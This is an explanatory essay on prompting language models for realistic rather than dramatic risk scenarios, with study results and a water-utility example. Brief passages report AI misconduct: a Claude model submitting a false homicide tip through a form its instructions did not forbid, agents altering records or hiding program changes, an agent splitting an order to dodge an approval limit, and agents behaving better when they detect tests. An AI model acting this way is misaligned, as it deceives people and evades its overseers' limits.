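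A gap in the instructions made the false tip possible. They barred the model from logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A scenario writer who started from this cause would write a list of forbidden actions, leave one out and see what the model does, whereas starting from the outcome would probably lead them to invent a model that deliberately misleads detectives.

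These cases don't establish how common ordinary causes are, because Anthropic was searching for serious events and chose which ones to describe. But the scenarios its researchers design have also become more ordinary. Earlier scenarios involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In newer case studies, agents alter records, hide a change to a program or mislabel a transcript. The utility could test its ordering agent similarly, by requiring approval for any order above $5,000 and checking whether the agent splits a $9,000 order in two.

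## Asking for scenarios so that ordinary failures appear

Anthropic's researchers design their ordinary scenarios largely by hand. A planner who relies on a language model can instead change the request. The changes range from adding one sentence to replacing the language model with other software. Most of the evidence about them comes from forecasting questions, creative writing and surveys, so it applies only indirectly to risk scenarios.

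### A warning or a reminder

The least work is to add a sentence such as "avoid dramatic scenarios". Tests of similar warnings are discouraging. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 37 variations on a plain request for a probability. They used 100 yes-or-no questions and four models from 2024, and they measured accuracy with the Brier score:

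Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and the four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
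| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Beware of anchoring, or sticking too closely to a first number | +0.001 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning, which updates a starting probability with evidence | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

The warnings had no effect. The two questions about frequency helped slightly, but the gains were statistically significant only in the simpler of two planned analyses. The harm from the last two additions was significant in both. Combining the more promising additions in a second round produced no reliable gain.

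Other warnings have done little better, including the one about optimism that Cho and Koshiyama gave GPT-5.4. Huang and colleagues, whose warnings made judgment errors slightly worse, sharply reduced the models' habit of choosing the first option in a list. That habit may be easier to correct because ignoring the order of a list requires no knowledge of the world, whereas correcting for drama requires knowing which failures are common. A planner with room for one more sentence in the prompt would therefore do better to ask which failures happen most often than to add a warning.

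### Named levels of severity

A planner can also spell out the full range of an event and require a scenario at each level. For a loss of water pressure, the levels might be:

1. One street has weak pressure for an afternoon.
2. One district boils its water for two days.
3. Half the city has no supply for a week.
4. The whole city depends on tanker trucks for a month.

Asking for scenarios at several levels of severity guards against the error FutureSearch described, in which an agent judged an event by its most extreme version. The levels should include numbers, because Soleimani's model followed numerical ranges closely but, without them, labeled almost everything "severe".

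One scenario per level covers the levels equally, which is wrong for a planner who needs scenarios weighted by frequency. Suppose the utility's log has 900, 90, 9 and 1 failures at the four levels, from mildest to most severe. The two most severe levels make up 1% of the failures but half of the scenarios, an over-representation ratio of 50. Levels also don't specify the cause, so a model could still write the mildest failure as a vandal closing a valve.

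### Quotas for classes and causes

Quotas deal with both problems. The planner uses the target mix to decide how many scenarios each class of failure should get, then sets separate quotas for causes. Without quotas for causes, a request for three pump failures could produce three scenarios about sabotage.

Six classes, five causes and three levels of severity make 90 combinations, far too many for a set of ten scenarios to cover. A more practical request fixes totals within each list, such as one deliberate act and two severe scenarios. A single catastrophic attack would count toward both totals, so a planner who doesn't want that combination has to rule it out in the request.

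The planner should decide how many scenarios of each kind to request, because models often fail to follow proportions that they can describe. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) cites two studies for this weakness. For a large set, the planner can use a spreadsheet to draw a class, a cause and a level at random in the target proportions, then ask the model to write one scenario for each draw.

Quotas can't add a class that nobody thought to name. They may also push a model to invent something absurd to fill a place, so the request should let the model leave places empty. Quotas also hide the model's own bias, because if the model follows them, every named class has a ratio of 1 against the chosen target. Measuring dramatization therefore requires a second set of scenarios generated without quotas.

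### The likely route before the worst one

Asking "How would this most probably happen?" before "What is the worst way it could happen?" gets the model to give the ordinary explanation first. It is unclear whether this improves the model's judgment. Schoenegger and colleagues tried several prompts, including a premortem, in which the model imagines that the event has happened and explains how, then imagines that it has not happened and explains that too. The premortem lowered the Brier score by 0.008, which could easily be due to chance.

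A small pilot in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) suggests that the order in which a model gives its estimates can matter. GPT-4o-mini estimated probabilities from facts in short stories. Its average error was 10.9 percentage points when it gave one answer and 19.3 when it gave five candidates in any order. When it committed to a single estimate before listing five candidates from lowest to highest, the error fell to 7.3. Each version had only four problems, and none involved listing failures.

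A model that has just described an ordinary failure may also stay too close to it when asked for the worst case. After explaining a worn bearing, for example, it might offer ten worn bearings. Planners who also need stress scenarios should ask for them in a new conversation.

### Different roles

Giving a model a role can change the tone of its answers, as the six attitudes did in the study by Fröhling and colleagues, but it is a less reliable way to get variety. A planner who asks the same question of a model playing a maintenance supervisor, a purchasing clerk and a night operator may not get different ordinary failures from each.

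*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) counted the survey questions on which a model gave the same answer every time. Without a persona, the model did this on 10 of 193 questions. Across ten personas, the count averaged 9.8 and ranged from 6 for a Latin American persona to 17 for a liberal one, so the personas did not make the model less rigid overall. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, switching models changed the estimates much more than switching roles did.

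Giving the model a role can also skew its scenarios in a new way, since a model playing a head of security will probably write about attacks. A page of a real supervisor's notes is likely to help more than the job title, because it contains facts about the utility that the model has no other way to get.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who blame mode collapse on raters' taste for familiar text, also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. They call it verbalized sampling, and it works as follows:

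1. The request asks for several answers at once, usually five, each with a probability.
2. It tells the model to sample them from the full range of possible answers, or only from answers with a probability below 10%.
3. The user draws one answer from the list, either in proportion to the stated probabilities or with equal chances.
4. The user repeats the request until there are enough answers.

The idea is that each kind of request brings out its own most typical response. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke. A request for five gets a typical list, which has some variety. A request for five jokes with their probabilities should get something close to the distribution the model learned before post-training.

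By an automatic measure, the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one piece at a time. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

In a test on one open model, direct requests kept only 24% of the diversity the model had before post-training, while verbalized sampling kept 67%.

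For jokes, though, the plain list accounts for nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities. It asked models for as many answers as possible to simple questions and measured coverage, or how many of the valid answers appeared. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, adding probabilities lowered coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% in one prompt format and raised it from 76.3% to 77.6% in another. Asking for a list without probabilities may be enough for many planners.

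The stated probabilities may not match real-world frequencies, because the method is meant to recover what the model learned from text. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name US states with probabilities, and the results closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, with a divergence of 0.12, where 0 is a perfect match. For risks, such a match would be a fault, because a model that matched Gordon and Van Durme's web text would estimate that planes account for 23% of all car, motorcycle and plane crashes, when their real share was 0.002%.

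Verbalized sampling can sometimes bring a model's output closer to real behavior. When models played people deciding how much to give to a charity, it brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants. This result doesn't show whether the method also produces realistic frequencies for events such as pump failures.

Suppose a model lists five possible failures for a water utility: a ransomware attack (40%), a burst main (25%), a drought (15%), a worn bearing (12%) and a late chlorine delivery (8%). If the planner draws scenarios using these probabilities, about 40% will be ransomware attacks, compared with about 20% if every failure is equally likely to be drawn. Neither figure comes from the utility's log, so the planner would do better to use the list as a source of ideas and set quotas for each type of failure.

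Asking only for answers with a probability below 10% selects answers that are unusual for the model, which may or may not describe rare events. A late chlorine delivery, for example, could be a common problem that people seldom write about. This option might therefore uncover ordinary failures, but it could just as easily produce bizarre ones.

### Why more sampling adds little

Planners who want more variety often raise the temperature or ask again. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, explain why this often disappoints. A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. In tests across 14 models, they found two problems:

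- A few acceptable tokens take most of the probability. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" to a request for a random city.
- The other acceptable tokens lie far down the ranking, mixed with unacceptable ones. A higher temperature raises the chances of both, so errors can grow faster than useful variety. Cutting off the ranking at some point either loses good options or lets bad ones in.

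The losses multiply as the text gets longer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as the effective number of valid answers that a model uses, divided by the number that exist. Under simplified assumptions, they prove a limit for a model whose answers must nearly all be valid:

diversity ≤ about 1 ÷ 2^m

Here m is the number of points where the text has more than one valid continuation. With ten such points, the model effectively uses at most about 0.1% of the valid answers. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking acceptable tokens.

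In the study, all valid answers count equally, but a planner values some more than others. The extra variety could consist of more kinds of attack, and in Elbaum and Panter's war game, a higher temperature also led to more violence. Naming a class of failure in the prompt is more direct. If the prompt includes the words "pump bearing", the model doesn't have to produce them by chance.

### Several estimates of one probability

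Averaging several guesses by the same person can improve accuracy, so planners might ask a model for several estimates of each scenario's probability. Jhang tested this on six model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The prompt asked for five estimates with weights that add up to 1. In one example, a model estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drove a truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, and their weighted average was 1.925%, close to the 2% it had given when asked directly.

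The effect on biases depended on the model. Jhang measured how far an irrelevant number pulled an estimate, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the estimate moved fully with the number). Asking for five estimates reduced the pull on the small model Qwen3-8B from 0.95 to 0.34, but raised it for gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20.

Jhang also specified 45 tests in advance, some of which concerned other features of the prompts. Eleven confirmed an effect, but only one effect was clearly large enough to matter by the study's own standard, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an outcome had occurred, it should have rated that outcome as certain, but the five-estimate format moved its answers about 10 points further from certainty. The same format moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers about 4 points closer.

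A follow-up traced part of the harm to the request for weights, which raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. Using the weights in the average changed the errors by less than 0.1 point. This is another reason not to request probabilities in the same prompt as the scenarios.

Models can rate a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts. In four of the set-ups, this excess shrank by an average of 2.3 to 3.4 points when models rated the two together. This is one of the smaller confirmed effects, but a planner could use it to check a long story by asking for the probabilities of the full sabotage story and of "any intrusion into the control system" in the same request.

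### Searching sequences of events

The most laborious option is to find scenarios by logical search instead of generating prose with a language model. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program called Polyscene that does this. An analyst first lists the actors, the possible events and the conditions for each event, and chooses the outcomes that distinguish one future from another. A script sets the starting point from news and other records. The program then searches all permitted sequences up to a maximum number of events and returns one scenario for each distinct outcome.

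In the main example, the actors were China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and the scenarios started on January 1, 2021. The outcomes were defined by which of the 15 pairs of countries ended up at war. With at most five events, Polyscene returned eight scenarios, in which five different pairs went to war. By January 1, 2026, three of those pairs had actually fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs had.

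Someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three wars about once in 45 tries. But these pairs were already tense or hostile in 2021, so a well-informed person would have done much better than chance. The team also ran the exercise after the wars had happened and presents it as an illustration, not a test.

Polyscene deliberately doesn't rank scenarios by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage over unfamiliar ones. This counters sameness but doesn't reduce tail skew, because a war between Iran and Ukraine gets a scenario just as a war between Russia and Ukraine does. Polyscene also has a rule that scenarios must challenge expectations. The rule removes the outcome without a war, so all eight scenarios end in war, but an analyst can switch it off.

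The limit on events can also favor sudden disasters over slow failures. A war between two hostile countries takes only two events, a build-up of forces and a strike. In a second example, about shipping through the Suez Canal, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock of parts, which is one event more than the limit allows. Polyscene therefore missed the stoppages at Tesla, Volvo Cars and other manufacturers in Europe in January 2024. A worn pump bearing also causes damage through a chain of small events, so a water utility would need a high limit.

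### A request for the water utility

For most utilities, a carefully written prompt is more practical than a logical model of the whole network. The prompt below asks for ten scenarios to help choose spare parts and drills. Its numbers are invented. A real utility would take them from its log and its target mix.

| Line of the prompt | Reason |
|---|---|
| We supply water to a city of 200,000 people and are choosing spare parts and drills for the next five years. | The decision calls for mostly common failures, and the size and period make the answers specific. |
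| The attached log counts our failures since 2021 by class and cause. Start from these counts. | The model doesn't have to infer base rates from what people write about. |
| Write ten scenarios in which customers lose water, pressure or safe quality. Take three from pumps and valves, three from pipes, and one each from power, treatment, control systems and source water. | Common classes get more places, and each rarer class still gets one. |
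| Across the set, four causes are wear, three are mistakes by staff or contractors, one is a late delivery, one is weather and one is a deliberate act. | The pump failures can't all turn into sabotage. |
| Five scenarios affect fewer than 500 homes for less than a day. Three are larger but stay within one district and one week. Two are worse. | Numbers define each level, and mild failures fill half the set. |
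| The deliberate act must not be one of the two worst. | This closes the loophole in the totals. Major attacks belong in a separate set of stress cases. |
| For each scenario, give the most likely route in at most five steps, including any purchasing, staffing or maintenance decision that contributed. | The likely route comes first, and the decision that left the utility without a spare stays visible. |
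| Use no names, dialogue or times of day. | Such details make a story more convincing without making it more likely. |
| Do not give probabilities. | The planner can estimate them later from the log or a separate question. |
| If you can't fill a place with a believable scenario, leave it empty and tell us which one. | The model has no need to invent an absurd failure. |
| Finally, list up to five kinds of failure that our classes leave out. | Quotas can't find a class that nobody named. |

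Nobody has tested this exact prompt, and its weak point is probably that the model must satisfy many conditions at once. The planner should count the classes, causes and levels in the answer. If the totals are wrong, it is safer to set the ten combinations in a spreadsheet first and then request the scenarios one at a time.

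## Checking a scenario set against records and with people

Even a careful prompt can leave out a class of failure or give it too many places. A planner can repair much of this after the model has finished, in four steps:

1. Assign each scenario to a class from a list fixed in advance.
2. Compare the share of each class with the target mix.
3. Fill the gaps with real cases from the reference record, including near misses.
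4. Move the surplus severe scenarios into a separate set and label it as a stress set.

For example, suppose the planner at the company with 50 generated outage scenarios wants an everyday set of 50 that matches the frequencies in the outage log.

| Class | Generated | Needed | To add from the log | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration error | 5 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Operator error | 6 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
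| Equipment fault | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Storm | 12 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Attack | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 32 | 32 |

Almost two thirds of the everyday set now comes from the log. The 29 surplus storm and attack scenarios become the stress set, where the planner can merge any with the same plot. The company still needs the stress set because the everyday set contains no attacks, which cause almost a fifth of the company's losses.

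Fröhling and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to sort risks into six categories, including social, legal and environmental. One team member independently classified 25 of the risks, and the model's labels scored 0.86 against that person's on a scale from 0 to 1. All 25 risks concerned the same product, so the check gives little evidence of how well the model sorted risks for other products.

Planners also need to remove copied entries from the record before counting the rest. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their AI models. About 64,000 mentioned risks, but 96% of those had text copied from a set of 2,672 cards, so a count of all 64,000 would consist mostly of copies.

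*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names three commonly used collections of AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the OECD AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC repository. AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public, and this definition adds to the bias of such records against slow harms.

### Putting real cases in the prompt

A planner can also show the model some real cases and ask for new scenarios, instead of adding the real cases by hand. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues tested this in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026). They used 9,964 reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and set aside 1,993 of them for comparison. The system collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff.

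Three small open models wrote reports for ten outcomes, such as a diverted flight, 20 times each. One version of the prompt gave only the format and the permitted values. The other added three real reports with the same outcome. The team then measured how far each generated report was from the most similar report it had set aside:

distance = 1 − (factors in both reports ÷ factors in either report)

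The distance ranges from 0, for identical factors (such as weather, flight phase and failed component), to 1, for no factors in common. The table also gives the share of invalid reports, which had the wrong format, a forbidden value or the wrong outcome.

| Model | Distance, no examples | Distance, three examples | Invalid, no examples | Invalid, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.54 | 4% | 13% |
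| Ministral-8B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 47% | 23% |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 39% | 43% |

The examples brought all three models' output closer to real cases, but only one model produced fewer invalid reports. The paper's headline 52% improvement in validity comes mostly from versions with extra training, which were almost unusable without examples.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of the gain in realism, because it was "a description of a plane crash" even when the outcome was a delayed flight or a maintenance visit. The models could learn from real reports how undramatic such events are, but a better prompt might have produced some of the same gain. The distance also doesn't measure coverage, since 200 versions of one common incident would score well.

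Mascia and colleagues also built a version in which a search program first chooses a combination of causes and the language model writes only the narrative. This removed the invalid combinations. The program favors combinations with a high plausibility score:

plausibility = share of single causes with a precedent + share of pairs with a precedent + …

One past case with the same outcome is enough to count as a precedent. Suppose a scenario blames a loss of pressure on a worn bearing and a missing spare, and the water utility's log has pressure losses from each cause but none from both together. Both causes have a precedent and the pair doesn't, so the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a possible 2. A cause logged once counts as much as one logged 200 times, so the planner still needs quotas to correct an excess of attacks.

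Safety rules can help where incident reports are thin. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAT*, generated hazardous situations for robots in homes, laboratories and factories. For each case, they retrieved five relevant entries from a collection of accident reports and safety guidance. They compared five models with and without this material and report the averages:

| Measure | Without retrieved material | With it |
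|---|---|---|
| Support for the case's claims in the evidence (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Infeasible cases | 26% | 14% |
| Distinct clusters per case generated | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The gain in support came partly from the study's design, because raters checked both versions against the retrieved material and only one version's model had been given it. The drop in infeasible cases is better evidence that retrieval helped. The gain in variety also suggests that giving a model real cases doesn't make its scenarios more alike, as some might worry.

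Lai and colleagues took only 42 of the 350 entries in the collection from accident reports. Because those reports miss many frequent hazards, they took the other 308 from standards and guidance. They turned a rule into a scenario by having a robot break it. For example, a warning to thaw and dry food before frying becomes a robot dropping frozen shrimp into hot oil. A utility could do the same with its maintenance manual, where breaking the rule "keep one spare bearing for each pump" produces the missing spare scenario. When experts audited 300 of the finished cases, about one in six failed at least one of three checks, so people still have to read the results.

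A planner can also search records for what a plan leaves out. *HARNESS* (2025) describes a system for hazardous US Department of Energy sites that retrieves past incidents relevant to a work plan and lists hazards and controls missing from it. RiskRAG, by Rao and colleagues, similarly drafts risk reports for AI models from 2,672 original model cards and 649 real incidents. In a study with 50 developers, 74% preferred its report to an ordinary model card. This suggests the reports are useful, but Rao and colleagues did not test whether the reports contain more of the risks that later cause harm.

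### Reweighting test results

Suppose the utility's testers notice the skew only after running 200 scenarios on the agent that orders spare parts. They sort the tests into two kinds and estimate how often each kind of situation arises in real use.

| Kind of test | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25 | 1 | 4% | 99% |
| Dramatic | 175 | 35 | 20% | 1% |

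The raw failure rate is 36 out of 200, or 18%. Weighting each rate by its share of real use gives a very different answer:

weighted rate = 0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 4.2%

The raw rate was therefore more than four times too high as an estimate for everyday use. But the weighted rate depends almost entirely on one failed test, and would have been 0.2% if the agent had passed it. One failure in 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 20%, so these tests don't show whether the agent handles ordinary orders well or badly.

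Running additional dramatic tests would hardly help, because all 175 dramatic tests together contribute only 0.2 percentage points. Running 250 ordinary tests, with ten failures, would narrow the range for ordinary orders to about 2% to 7%. More ordinary tests are therefore needed even when the results are weighted.

The dramatic tests still matter for a different target mix. If a dramatic failure causes 500 times as much loss as an ordinary one, dramatic situations account for about 96% of the expected loss. The testers should therefore report both failure rates next to the weighted one. The 20% is too low if the agent recognized some of the dramatic scenarios as tests and behaved better in them.

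### Agents for breadth, experts for judgment

Records contain only what has already happened, so a planner also needs people who know the work. Fröhling and colleagues recommend that these people start from the agents' list. Several of the seven senior specialists they interviewed found this easier than starting from a blank page.

The specialists removed some risks because they were too generic. One said of data breaches, "it's anything with AI". They rejected others because they were too vague, such as "changes in family values", or because the effect seemed positive. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of language models in safety engineering, reports similar faults in hazard lists, including generic and duplicate entries. It also reports that the lists missed rare hazards, which are harder for a reviewer to spot because they aren't there to review.

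The specialists also added 19 risks that the agents had missed. They included:

- differences between users, such as a toy that treats children of 3 and 12 alike, or an assisted-dying app that steers women with poor access to health care toward death
- warnings that reach nobody, as when a child tells only the toy about abuse
- the end of a product, when children grieve for a discontinued toy, and the electronic waste it leaves
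- changes in how people seek help and mourn, such as griefbots that take over funeral arrangements or replace the support of friends
- cultural backlash, for instance against girls who become enthusiastic about science through the toy
- grey markets in drugs, and a "death industry" outside the oversight of health care
- abuse of power, including local governments that pressure vulnerable people and a gradual acceptance of eugenics

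These risks are more specific than the agents' but not always milder. A discontinued toy is an ordinary event, but eugenics is as grave as anything the agents wrote. Experts may therefore be better at adding missing context than at making scenarios less severe.

To get more of the ordinary kind, Fröhling and colleagues recommend starting with small harms in people's lives and asking how they could add up to large ones. Their own agents had to end every chain with an effect on society. At the utility, the planner might start with a night operator who can't reach the supplier, then ask what would happen if this occurred at three stations in the same week.

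### Reviewers who see the list first

The specialists read the agents' risks before they looked for gaps, so nobody knows what they would have written without seeing those risks first. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that this order is dangerous in safety engineering because an AI's list narrows what its reviewers think of. The paper describes four mechanisms that cause this narrowing and gives each an illustrative value for the share of a reviewer's ability to find new hazards that remains.

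| Mechanism | Effect on the reviewer | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Thinks mainly of hazards that fit the list's categories | 80% |
| Attention | Spends most of the time checking the listed hazards | 30% |
| Confidence | Drops some new findings because the AI didn't have them | 70% |
| Time | Has less time, because managers saw the AI finish in minutes | 60% |

The four shares multiply to about 10%. Suppose an expert working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. A reviewer who starts from the AI's list then finds only 8.6% of what it missed (10% of 85%), and the final analysis contains:

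65% + 35% × 8.6% ≈ 68%

This is worse than the 85% the expert would have found without the AI. To break even, the reviewer would have to find 57% of what the list missed. Siddique compares this workflow with three others:

| Workflow | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI writes a list and an expert reviews it | 68% |
| Three experts and the AI work separately, then someone merges the results | 88% |
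| Experts do the analysis and the AI only handles formatting and paperwork | 84% |
| An expert writes a list first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The paper acknowledges that these percentages are not measurements, and the ranking depends on choices in the model. Siddique's most important choice is to cut the reviewer's ability by 40% for lack of time in the list-first workflow but not in the expert-first one. With the same cut, the expert-first workflow would find about 67%, no better than list-first. The calculation therefore supports asking people first only if they still have enough time to think.

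Experiments give some support to the idea that people underestimate causes a list leaves out. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how many of 100 failures each would explain. Another group saw the diagram with three of its seven main branches missing. These mechanics should have moved all of the missing failures to "other problems", but that category grew by only half as much as it should have. If the missing branches covered 40 failures, for example, "other problems" would grow by only about 20. A planner who reads a list without pump failures may make the same mistake.

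*Timing Matters* (2025) compared writers who used a language model before thinking on their own with writers who used it afterward. The first group had ideas more similar to the model's and gave the AI more of the credit. Similar ideas aren't necessarily bad, but they are a problem when the review is meant to find what the model missed.

Other results are mixed. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) summarizes one experiment in which AI images led designers to produce fewer and less varied ideas, and another in which AI help made designers less fixated on existing ideas. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, groups of experts without AI named 7 to 17 distinct risks per product, while groups who could ask an AI for suggestions named 23 to 32. However, the longer lists may contain more of the model's ideas and fewer of the experts' own.

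### Asking people first

Asking people for scenarios before showing them the model's keeps its output from influencing their ideas, but the request can still bias them. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, collected scenarios from 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators about how generative AI could harm the news. They deliberately didn't show participants a list of possible harms, but they asked for a short story with characters and a plot, and offered a bonus for the best ones, judged partly on creativity. A utility that gave its engineers these instructions would probably get stories about sabotage. It would do better to ask each person for the last five things that went wrong and two that nearly did.

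*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a workshop in Borås, Sweden, where people and ChatGPT developed scenarios together. Ten managers from a municipal energy and environmental company worked in groups to choose how seven trends in recycling might develop. ChatGPT turned each group's choices into a scenario, which the participants and facilitators revised. ChatGPT presented some trends as good that participants considered bad, and the disagreement led to a useful discussion.

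Six participants answered a survey afterward, and they tended to agree that they felt ownership of the scenarios. Half of them thought the scenario they had helped create was the best picture of the future. Persson and colleagues take this as a sign of little bias toward one's own work, but a random choice among the four scenarios would have produced a quarter. Six answers are too few to settle whether there was a bias. Each participant had also read a finished ChatGPT scenario before the groups made their choices. The workshop had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have thought of different futures without the model.

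On the present evidence, a utility should have its operators, purchasing staff and maintenance crew write their lists separately before anyone opens the model's list. Someone else can then merge them. Keeping the lists separate also allows a rough estimate of what is still missing, with a method that biologists use to count animals:

estimated total = kinds on the staff's list × kinds on the model's list ÷ kinds on both

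If the staff name 20 kinds of failure and the model names 15, with 10 on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The merged list has 25, so about five are probably missing. The real total is higher if the staff and the model tend to overlook the same things. If the staff have already seen the model's list, the overlap is of very little use for estimating the total.

### Technologies without a record

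Cho and Koshiyama found that stating a base rate in the prompt removed a model's tilt, but a new technology has no base rate, so planners have no frequencies to match. Fröhling and colleagues connect this to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to change early on, when people know least about its effects. Siddique adds that people often discover new kinds of failure only through incidents, years after the design decisions, and that companies usually keep their incident databases closed for legal and commercial reasons.

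A short record without failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the 95% confidence level. An ordering agent that has placed 300 orders without a mistake could still have a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean about 200 failures a year if it places 20,000 orders.

A model can't supply the missing record either. Fröhling and colleagues warn that models rearrange risks people have already anticipated. Persson and colleagues make a similar point about shocks such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which affected energy and materials in ways that would matter to a recycling company. Giving the model old incidents to work from may make its scenarios resemble the past even more.

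But a new system can usually fail in some of the same ways as the old one. The utility has never used an ordering agent, but it has years of records of late deliveries, wrong part numbers and misread dates, and the agent can cause or worsen all of these problems. Those records can supply scenarios but not their frequencies, because an agent may misread dates far more or far less often than a clerk. For failures that only an agent could cause, the planner can give each class equal coverage and mark its likelihood as unknown. The utility should log near misses from the first day so that within a year or two it has some frequencies to compare with the scenario set.
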